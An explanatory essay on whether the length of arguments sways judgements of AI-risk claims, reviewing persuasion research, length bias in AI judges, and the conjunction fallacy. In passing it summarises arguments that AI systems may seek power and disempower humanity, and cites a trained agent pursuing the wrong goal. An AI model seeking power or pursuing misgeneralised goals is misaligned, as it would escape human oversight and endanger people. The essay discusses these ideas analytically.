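# Does the length of an argument distort how people judge claims about AI risk?

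## What would it mean for length to distort a judgement?

Length bias is a change in someone's judgement caused by the length of a text rather than the support it offers for its claims. Psychologists have looked for it in human readers, and computer scientists have looked for it in AI models that grade other models' answers. It matters for the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe because people on both sides argue in long reports and books.

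*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that AI systems may seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The abstract gives the whole argument, six premises and a probability, in about 200 words. The full report takes about 40,000, and Carlsmith later cut it to under 20,000. Suppose someone reads the abstract and is not concerned, then reads the shortened report and becomes worried, though the premises are the same. This reader may have learned something from the longer text or may have been persuaded by its length alone, and an observer who sees only the change of mind can't tell which.

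### AI-risk claims, and why they run long

An AI-risk claim is a claim about how likely advanced AI is to cause catastrophic harm. Such claims can be warnings or reassurances. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of roughly 20,000 words, and restated the core of it in one paragraph of under 150 words in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

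Arguments for both kinds of claim grow longer for much the same reasons. Carlsmith's conclusion needs all six premises, and each premise needs its own defence. Extreme conclusions also need more support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticised the idea that a wide range of AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and wrote that so strong a claim needs a correspondingly strong argument. Answering objections adds length as well. Narayanan and Kapoor left out a point-by-point reply to their critics because it would have made their essay several times longer. So does explaining what is wrong with an argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlined the case for catastrophe in three claims and then described the gaps in it at far greater length.

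In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares called a book of about 60,000 words "concise", which it is by the standards of this literature. Häggström (2021) described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known 2014 book as an elaboration of an argument with two premises.

### Four things that "longer" can mean

Studies of long arguments differ in what they vary. Length, strictly, is the number of words, regardless of content. Argument quantity is the number of separate reasons for a conclusion. In studies of AI persuasion, information density means the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. Despite its name, it is a count, not a ratio. Elaboration is added detail or steps, as in a scenario that describes how a disaster would unfold.

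A twelve-word argument is enough to distinguish these four. Each row after the first changes one of them and keeps the other three the same.

| What grows | The argument | Words | Reasons | Checkable claims | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The lab should delay the model, because it failed a safety test. | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length | The lab really ought, all things considered, to delay the model, because the plain fact is that it failed a safety test. | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
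| Argument quantity | Delay the model: it failed a safety test, and caution is wise. | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information density | Delay the model: in May it failed 41 of 50 safety tests. | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Elaboration | Delay the model: it failed a safety test, so hackers will strike. | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row adds no checkable claim because nobody can check a forecast in advance.

A writer who adds a reason usually adds words and facts too, so a reader who seems to like long texts may really like informative ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of AI models that judge answers to questions about images, therefore measures the two preferences separately. For length, it takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that picks the better answer 80%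 of the time when it is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter would have a length bias of 20 percentage points.

### Being persuaded and being right

An experiment on persuasion can show that people changed their minds without showing that they moved towards the truth. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI model's predictions and, separately, how often their decisions were correct. In some cases the predictions came with explanations, which varied in how strongly they argued for the prediction. A persuasive explanation leads people to follow the AI more often, which makes their decisions more accurate when the prediction is correct and less accurate when it is wrong.

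Philosophers have an older way to separate a good argument from a convincing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of its examples, every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. That argument is valid but not sound, because its premises are false. In another, every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so he is a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true when John Paul II was pope, but the argument is invalid because a cook could live at the Vatican too.

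Neither validity nor soundness depends on an argument's length. Adding ten thousand words about what toasters are made of would leave the first argument valid but unsound. The pope example shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

People argue over AI risk on both grounds. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, disputed the validity of what they call the standard argument. Its first premise is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon argued that the first premise needs a notion of general intelligence and the second a notion of instrumental intelligence (roughly, skill at reaching whatever goal one has). If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow from them.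 In an online discussion of the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, they added that AI might still be an existential risk.

Other versions of the argument are clearly valid, so the only dispute is over whether their premises are true. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines one with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper considers four ways in which one of these premises could fail. Scientific barriers might stop progress, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. That is a lot of text about an argument that fits on one line, but most of it is needed to give reasons for and against each premise.

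Most AI-risk arguments do not try to prove their conclusions. Stanford's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, a short online guide, distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are supposed to give some grounds for it. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise and ends with an estimate far below certainty. For an argument like this, the useful question is how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Outside logic textbooks, "validity" often refers to this kind of support.

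### When a preference for length is a bias

Length bias, then, is a change in judgement that length causes when the support for the conclusion stays fixed. The last condition carries most of the weight. Researchers who study automatic scoring have written it down exactly. *Penalizing Length* (2025) concerns AI models that estimate the quality of translations, and defines the bias at a given length *l* as

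Bias(*l*) = (average score the model gives to translations of length *l*) − (their true quality),

where every translation in a comparison has the same true quality. A positive number means that the model overrates texts of that length, and a negative number means that it underrates them. The models in that study mostly underrated long translations, and more so as length grew. So the bias can run against long texts as well as for them. Someone who waves away a 40,000-word report because it is 40,000 words long has made the same kind of mistake as someone who believes it for that reason.

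A judge can be unbiased and still take length into account. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models, which score answers during another AI model's training. It uses school mathematics questions because a correct answer to one can be very short or several hundred words long. The test requires that wordiness alone never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but it doesn't require the model to treat all lengths alike in every setting.

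The reader who shrugged at Carlsmith's abstract but took the longer version seriously has therefore not necessarily made an error. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026), for example, opens with four short steps and then runs to about 3,000 words. Some of the extra text supports the argument. It reports that the heads of the leading AI companies have said they aim to build human-level or superhuman systems, and explains why developers shape a model's behaviour through training and cannot simply specify it. A reader who did not know these things has good reason to revise their judgement. But Linch, who had complained that other introductions to AI risk carry too many extraneous details, also admitted to leaving some in to keep the article entertaining. A reader's overall reaction does not show whether the evidence or the extraneous details produced it.

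A correlation between length and score doesn't by itself show that length distorts judgement, because the longer answers may also be better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six judges mark answers against a list of criteria. For every judge, the longer answers to a given question tended to score higher (the median rank correlations ran from 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet one group of answer sheets was about 2.3 times as long as the other, near 520 characters an answer against 230, and the two groups' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. The researchers' explanation is that, on any one question, the answer that meets more of the criteria is both longer and better. This is probably right, but different AI models wrote the short and the long sheets. If the terser model also gave better answers, the judges could have rewarded length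 even though the averages were almost equal.

### The experiment that would show it

Random assignment removes that kind of doubt. An experimenter writes a short and a long version of one argument. The long version can repeat itself and use wordier sentences, but independent checkers confirm that it adds no reasons, factual claims or steps to the argument. The experimenter then randomly assigns each participant one version to read. Without random assignment, the people who finished a long report would mostly be people who already cared about the subject. After reading, each participant says how probable the conclusion is. If the two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain, length caused the difference.

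Questions with known answers also let us measure whether length helps readers tell true conclusions from false ones. If the long version raises readers' average confidence from 60% to 70% when the conclusion is true, and from 50% to 60% when it is false, readers have become more confident but no better at telling the two apart. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this design. The researchers had language models explain their answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions at three different lengths, and asked people how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. One difference from the ideal design is that the researchers prompted the models for longer explanations instead of padding a fixed text.

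Claims about AI risk can't yet be checked against a known answer. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many people now alive could expect to see the claims confirmed or falsified. A review on Lawfare, a legal and national-security site, found that the case in Soares's book, co-written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends on three open questions that the two may not be able to settle: how hard it is to align an AI system's goals with human ones, whether a misaligned system would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, arguing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people may not be able to tell whether "artificial general intelligence" exists even after someone has built it.

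An experimenter could test whether padding an argument changes people's estimates of AI risk. Since repeating a claim doesn't make it truer, a change would suggest that length had distorted their judgement, but it wouldn't show whether the padding had made their estimates more or less accurate.

If an experiment varies length with anything subtler than padding, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as support, which is part of what people in this debate disagree about. Writers who worry about AI often cite a simple game-playing agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. In a new setting full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. They take this as evidence that a trained system can pick up the wrong goal. Thorstad replies that no such example comes close to the degree of failure that a catastrophe would require, and that many of them involve very simple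 systems. So if an experimenter cut this example to shorten the argument, Thorstad would think little of value had been lost, while the people who cite it would think the shorter version had less evidence.

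## Do people find longer arguments more convincing when the extra length adds nothing?

Sometimes they do. Two experiments changed little besides the number of words, and the longer text did better in both. In one, length clearly swayed only the students who knew least about the subject. In the other, machine-learning researchers rated how good a text was rather than whether they believed it. Most other experiments varied the number of reasons, and extra reasons sometimes helped a case and sometimes weakened it. None of these experiments concerned AI risk.

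### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research starts from a theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They describe two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, readers use what they already know to judge whether the arguments hold up. On the peripheral route, they rely on something easier, such as a rule of thumb or how likeable the speaker is. ("Elaboration" here means the reader's own thinking, not detail that a writer adds.) Judging arguments carefully takes motivation and ability, so people who lack either tend to use the peripheral route. The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

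Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a multiple-choice exam. A student who has studied relates each question to what they remember and picks the most plausible answer. A student who doesn't know the material, or doesn't care, uses rules like "the answer is seldom (a)". That student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general. The well-prepared student can still get the answer wrong, and in the theory, people on the central route can still reason badly.

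Length can serve as one of these rules. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggested that people may learn that "length implies strength" if the compelling arguments they have come across were mostly longer and more detailed than the weak ones. The rule is sensible, since good arguments often need more words. But it fails when the extra words add nothing, and a reader on the peripheral route is unlikely to notice that.

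Petty and Cacioppo argue that any feature of a message, including its length, can serve as an argument in itself, trigger a rule of thumb, or change how much the reader thinks and in which direction. A longer text might do all three at once, because it may contain more reasons, look better researched and tire the reader out.

### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo had tried to separate these effects two years earlier, in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read a message in favour of a new comprehensive exam at their university. It contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students were told that the exam would start the following year, so they might have to take it. Others were told that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. All the students then rated the proposal on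 nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts about it.

Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, quote a strong argument and a weak one. The strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. The weak one was that requiring exams of graduate students but not undergraduates is like racial discrimination.

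Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, summarises Petty and Cacioppo's results. Students with little at stake, who would never take the exam, found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with a lot at stake, who might have to take it, found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments *less* persuasive than three weak ones. The first group also found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, while the second group found the three strong ones more persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo's explanation was that the first group were going by the number of arguments and the second group were reading them.

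*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo called a message "strong" if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and "weak" if they had mostly unfavourable ones. That tests what persuades thoughtful people, not whether an argument is valid. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe noticed that if a "strong" message failed to persuade careful readers, a researcher could keep the theory by deciding that the message had not been strong after all. So the students with something at stake probably did pay more attention to content, but the experiment doesn't show that they were better judges of reasoning.

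The experiment also varied the number of arguments rather than adding padding, and someone who finds nine strong arguments more convincing than three may be right to. The uninvolved students' response to weak arguments looks more like a mistake. Six more weak arguments made the case more convincing to them, though they would presumably have thought little of those arguments if they had stopped to consider them.

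Mock trials have the same problem, because jurors who hear more arguments also learn more about the case. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) asked people to imagine being jurors and gave them one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and one, four or seven from the defence. Catapano reports that the more arguments the prosecution had, the guiltier people thought the defendant, and that extra arguments helped the defence in the same way. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, cites this experiment for the idea that extra arguments persuade by giving people more information, and cites Petty and Cacioppo's for the rule of thumb that more arguments are better.

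### The same reasons in more words

Wood and colleagues came closer to varying length alone. They gave 120 psychology students in Milwaukee two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done to preserve it. The total number of items measured how much each student could recall on the subject. One to two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not much in favour of preservation and gave three reasons. Some students read strong reasons (for example, environmental rules raise unemployment) and others read weak ones (for example, a third world war will destroy most life anyway, so future generations won't be around to appreciate the environment). Each reason came in a short form of roughly 70 to 85 words or a long form of about 160. The long forms were wordier and more detailed but gave essentially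 the same information, and students in a pretest had rated the two forms as similarly strong.

The 39 students who had listed the fewest items moved further towards the speaker's view if they read the long version. With strong reasons, they averaged 4.92 on a 15-point scale after the long version and 3.59 after the short one. With weak reasons, the averages were 5.86 and 4.21. The difference is about 1.5 points, which a very rough calculation from the published statistics puts at 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. All these averages were still on the pro-preservation half of the scale. Among the 40 students who had listed the most items, the long version moved the average only 0.06 points further with strong reasons and 0.17 with weak ones.

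The difference between the groups is less certain than it appears from those numbers. Each combination of knowledge, length and strength had only 8 to 14 readers, and the direct test of whether length affected the three knowledge groups differently was not statistically significant. Length may matter mostly to people who know little, or it may matter somewhat to everyone and the experiment was too small to detect it.

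The students did not rate the long arguments significantly more valid than the short ones. They did rate the speaker as more expert when he talked for longer, but judging by the averages, this came mainly from the students who knew most, and those students didn't change their minds. In the group that was persuaded by length, length had no clear effect on ratings of the arguments or the speaker. If this held up in a larger sample, it would mean that people can be more persuaded by a long text without thinking it better argued, and they might find the effect hard to notice in themselves.

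The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial with experts at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, reported in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023). Researchers who submit a paper there receive written reviews from other researchers. Goldberg and colleagues wrote longer versions of ten of these reviews by hand, each of a different paper. They repeated the heading of each text box as an introductory sentence, copied the summary into the sections on strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in words, and pasted in the paper's abstract. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any new assessment of the papers.

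The judges were 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference, 124 of them as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Each judge received a paper and, at random, either the short or the long version of one review of it. None had seen the original review, and the researchers did not mention their interest in length.

On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If you pick one judge of the long version of a review and one judge of the short version, the long version gets the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If length had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The judges also rated four aspects of each review on five-point scales. Padding raised the score for coverage most, by 0.83 points, because it filled boxes that had looked rather empty. More worryingly, judges agreed more strongly that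 the padded reviews' evaluations were "well supported", even though the padding contained no support. That score rose by only 0.31 points.

The same researchers asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. Authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended rejection. The half-point effect of nearly tripling a review's length was therefore about 40% as large as the effect of recommending acceptance instead of rejection. The length effect was smaller among meta-reviewers than among ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58), but there were too few meta-reviewers to conclude that experience makes people less susceptible to it.

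The judges were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and nothing depended on their scores. They might have read more carefully if a prize or someone's reputation had been at stake. They also hadn't reviewed these papers, and someone who had might have spotted the padding sooner.

The larger limitation, for anyone interested in belief, is that Goldberg and colleagues measured how judges rated a review's quality and did not ask whether they came to share the reviewer's opinion of the paper. Someone can find a review thorough and still disagree with it. By analogy, the trial gives some reason to expect that readers will rate a padded report on AI risk as more thorough and better supported than a concise one, but much less reason to expect that they will think a catastrophe more likely. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, in which longer explanations from language models raised people's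 confidence in the answers, is closer to a test of belief.

### When extra reasons weaken a case

Other experimenters have found that adding to an argument can make it less persuasive. Whether it does may depend on how people combine reasons. Suppose a reader is deciding whether a company should delay an AI model. The reader gives 8 points out of 10 to the reason that the model failed a safety test, and 2 points to each of three minor reasons, such as allowing more time for marketing. If the reader adds up the points, the minor reasons raise the case for a delay from 8 to 14. If the reader averages them, the minor reasons lower it from 8 to 3.5, even though each one favours a delay. Psychologists who study how people form impressions call this drop a dilution effect.

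People seem to average the value of a product's parts rather than add it up. In earlier work that Weaver and colleagues describe, people thought a scholarship of $1,750 was less generous if it came with an extra $15 for books. People would not necessarily judge arguments the same way. A low-value extra can make a whole package seem less valuable, but a weak argument against smoking, such as that it makes a car smell, has no bearing on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

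Obermaier and Koch tested arguments directly in four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024). Participants read a made-up news article or Facebook post that gave either one strong reason for a proposal or the same reason after three or four weaker ones. They then rated the proposal on a five-point scale.

| Proposal | Participants | Strong reason alone | With clearly weak reasons | With moderate reasons |
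|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| Reroute a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Yearly health check for young adults | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Obermaier and Koch meant the extra reasons in the first experiment to be weak. The strong reason for the renovation was that better heating and insulation would cut pollution, while the extra reasons included replacing broken terrace tiles. But participants rated the extra reasons slightly above the middle of the scale for strength, and support for the renovation went up. In the railway experiment, the extra reasons (a quieter ride with fewer curves and less vibration) got lower ratings, and support went down. Obermaier and Koch guessed afterwards that the strength of the extra reasons explained the difference. They then tested this on the health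 check, using reasons that a separate group had already rated. As they had guessed, moderate reasons raised support and weak ones lowered it.

Averaging can produce both results if readers also average in the opinion they started with. Without that starting opinion, any reason weaker than the best one would pull the average down. Suppose the reader in the earlier example begins at 0 and gives that starting opinion the same weight as one reason. The strong reason alone moves them to (0 + 8) / 2 = 4. Adding three weak reasons worth 2 each lowers this to (0 + 8 + 6) / 5 = 2.8, while adding three moderate reasons worth 5 each raises it to (0 + 8 + 15) / 5 = 4.6. An extra reason helps if it is stronger than the reader's current opinion, even if it is weaker than the best reason so far. Obermaier and Koch didn't test this explanation, but it fits the direction of their results.

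The drops in support were modest, at around 0.3 to 0.45 of a standard deviation. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. They also always put the weak reasons first, so it isn't clear that weak reasons would reduce support as much if they came last. Some of the weak reasons were close to irrelevant, such as the claim that the health check was a chance to get out of one's daily routine.

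Adding weaker reasons can apparently make an argument less persuasive, even when those reasons are fairly good. Weaver and colleagues cut a US government health agency's list of ten reasons to quit smoking down to the two most serious. On a seven-point scale, smokers who saw the short list were more inclined to quit (5.36) than smokers who saw all ten reasons (3.90). With a list of reasons to vote, 107 students were more likely to say they would vote after reading the best three (6.25) than after reading all ten (5.54).

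Participants had rated the eight reasons that Weaver and colleagues cut from the smoking list as fairly serious, at 5.79 out of 7 on average, against 6.61 for the best two. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that moderate reasons help. Averaging can't fully explain the result either, because smokers who saw the full list rated the severity of smoking's consequences at only 4.80, below even the weaker reasons' average. The experiment included just 34 smokers, so part of the gap may well be chance.

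A weak reason is still a reason, so dilution isn't strictly a response to padding. But if each extra reason gives the conclusion a little support, a reader who becomes less convinced is making the opposite mistake from one who is persuaded by length alone. The exception is an argument so bad that it casts doubt on its author. For example, someone who reads that an exam policy is like racial discrimination may reasonably wonder what else the writer has got wrong.

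Writers tend to expect more arguments to be more persuasive. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people to choose between the two smoking lists for a campaign, 88% chose the long one. Catapano asked 249 people whether many or few arguments would persuade better, and 59% said many.

### Suspicion of people who argue too much

Readers also judge the person making the argument. Catapano and two colleagues showed 369 people an Instagram post that gave either three or nine reasons to like a brand of coffee. The person who gave nine seemed more expert and more biased. Readers liked the coffee slightly more after nine reasons but were no more interested in trying it. In a second experiment, 374 people read either one positive review of a restaurant or ten by the same customer. The customer who wrote ten again seemed more expert and more biased, and the number of reviews did not affect what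 people thought of the restaurant.

Catapano argues that the two impressions cancel out, because seeming expert makes someone more persuasive and seeming biased makes them less so. This is plausible, but it relies on statistical analysis of the participants' ratings, because the experimenters randomly assigned the number of arguments and did not separately vary how biased or expert the person seemed.

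In *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson found that people's impression of a product improved with each marketing claim up to the third, and that scepticism grew from the fourth. *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, a newsletter article for people who give presentations, describes a comparison in which further claims kept helping when the source had nothing to gain. So people were probably wary because of the motive they saw behind the claims.

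Three is unlikely to be a general limit. In Catapano's third experiment, 969 people read between one and ten reviews by the same customer, and they already judged the customer more biased at two than at one. Most (84%) expected a customer to post only one review of a restaurant, and Catapano suggests that people become suspicious when someone exceeds what is normal for the setting. The norm may be higher for an editorial, and is presumably higher still for a book-length argument. If motive matters as much as Shu and Carlson's comparison suggests, people should be more suspicious of a company that gives nine reasons why its own AI system is safe than of an academic who gives the same nine, but neither team tested anything like this.

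### When each pattern appears

Padding seems to help most when readers know little about the subject or are grading a text as a whole. Extra reasons help when they are decent, or when readers have too little at stake to examine them. They make the argument less convincing when they are clearly weak and readers notice. Further reasons may have no effect if the persuader has something to gain and has already said more than usual. The effects that depend on the reader are the least certain, because the experiments on involvement disagree.

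Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, which matches Petty and Cacioppo's result for strong arguments. Among students who expected to discuss something else, the likeable speaker was more persuasive and the number of arguments made no difference. These students had less reason to examine the arguments, so they should have been more likely to judge by the number. Perhaps they used only one short cut, and liking the speaker was the easier one.

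*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes a retest in which the experimenter tried to make some students care about the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. Whether students were given three or nine arguments of moderate quality made no significant overall difference to anything the experimenter measured. Moderate arguments give careful readers little reason to be more or less persuaded by a larger number, so the result is little evidence about them. But less involved students should have found nine arguments more persuasive than three, and that effect would have raised the overall average.

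How much people enjoy thinking may also matter. Weaver and colleagues gave 54 students who wanted to be fit either ten reasons to exercise or the best three. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort reported stronger intentions to exercise after three reasons than after ten (4.99 against 3.66 out of 7). Students who scored low leaned slightly the other way, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The two-route account predicts this pattern, since careful readers would notice the weaker reasons and the others wouldn't mind them. But Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose topics that meant little to their participants. On the two-route account, more reasons should have impressed these participants, yet weak reasons still made the arguments less convincing. Their texts were short enough that even a casual reader could hardly miss a bad reason.

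Some psychologists dispute the idea that there are two routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argued for one process, in which people treat both arguments and cues as evidence for a conclusion. On this view, a reader who trusts a long text because it is long is using length as evidence, whether good or bad, and will rely on it most when it is easier to take in than the arguments. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a dissertation built around a meta-analysis of how supporting information changes attitudes, preferred a model in which people's mental capacity expands to meet demand, so readers could weigh the arguments and still be influenced by the cues. That model concerns supporting evidence, though, so it may not apply to extra length that adds nothing.

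If either alternative is right, length could distort the judgment of motivated readers too, particularly when the arguments are hard to follow. A two-route theorist could agree about very technical arguments, since motivation doesn't help readers who are unable to evaluate them.

All the experiments that varied wording or reasons in this way used short texts. The longer interviews in Wood and colleagues' experiment contained about 480 words of argument, and the padded peer reviews averaged 755. Anyone could finish one of these in a few minutes. Carlsmith's full report on power-seeking AI is more than fifty times as long as a padded review, and many people who know it is long will never finish it. Its length may be one of the few things they can judge it by.

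## Do detailed scenarios and many-step arguments seem more probable than they are?

Detailed scenarios often seem more probable than they are. In several experiments, people judged an outcome more probable when it was paired with a plausible cause, although adding a condition can't make a scenario more probable. Many-step arguments can seem either more or less probable than they are. Readers may accept a series of likely-sounding steps without noticing how quickly the uncertainty builds up, or they may give each step a cautiously low probability, multiply, and get an answer that is much too low.

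### Adding steps and adding routes

Suppose a conclusion depends on six steps, and each step has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Even at 90% a step, it is only about 53%, so someone who finds every step very likely should still be unsure of the conclusion.

Suppose a disaster could happen through any of five independent routes, each with a 5% chance. People avoid it only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The chance of disaster is therefore about 0.23, more than four times the chance of any single route.

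An argument is conjunctive if every step must be true for the conclusion to hold, and disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough. Adding a step to a conjunctive argument should lower a reader's confidence, and adding a route to a disjunctive one should raise it, but only if the reader had overlooked that step or route. Spelling out a step that the conclusion always needed doesn't make the conclusion less likely. But extra words can justify more confidence if they give evidence for an existing step.

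### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. This is called the conjunction rule: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people obey this rule. They told 142 students about Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

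The error persisted across groups and versions of the question. Another group of students read the correct argument and the mistaken one side by side, and 65% found the mistaken one more convincing. When people were asked which statement they would bet on for $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the mistake. Doctors did no better than students on medical versions of the problem.

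A causal link between two details can make them seem more probable together than one of them is alone, just as a resemblance can. In one question, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the corresponding mistake when the age was that of a different, unrelated man.

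This matters for scenarios, which consist largely of causes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances that various events would happen in 1983. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the outcome with a possible cause. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.

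| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | A California earthquake | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

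Forecasters who were asked about an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break thought it more than three times as likely, on average, as a second group thought a diplomatic break for any reason. At least one group's average must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The first group may have been swayed by a good story, or the second may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. If the second group guessed too low, the added detail helped by reminding people of a real danger. Similarly, someone whose estimate of AI risk rises after reading a scenario may have been swayed by the story or reminded of a real danger.

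### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some psychologists think that people's answers to the Linda problem reflect how they understand language more than how they reason. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, and that people reasonably choose one that makes the description of Linda relevant, which it wouldn't be if the question were purely mathematical. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. When the students were asked to paraphrase "probability" for someone who didn't know the word, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Most were closer to "possibility" or "conceivability".

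They also found that people made the error less often after rating how typical Linda was of each category. These people had already used the description, so they were freer to read the next question mathematically. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among people thinking aloud.

This is a good explanation of some of the Linda results, but it fits the forecasts less well. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities, and each saw only one version, so they had no reason to read "a suspension of relations" as "a suspension without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in bets on rolls of a die, where the instructions did not mention probability. In those bets, 65% of students playing for real money chose a sequence that could not be the most likely to come up.

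Asking for counts also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students the Linda problem in terms of numbers of women, and none of them gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

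But those students saw all the categories together, which makes it easier to notice that one contains another. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency can be badly biased as well. Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, the average was 25 for "bank tellers" and 40 for "bank tellers and feminists". In the second, where people judged no other items, the difference disappeared when the wording ruled out reading "and" as "or". In the third, where people also judged several other items, the difference returned. The two sides still disagreed about what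 this meant.

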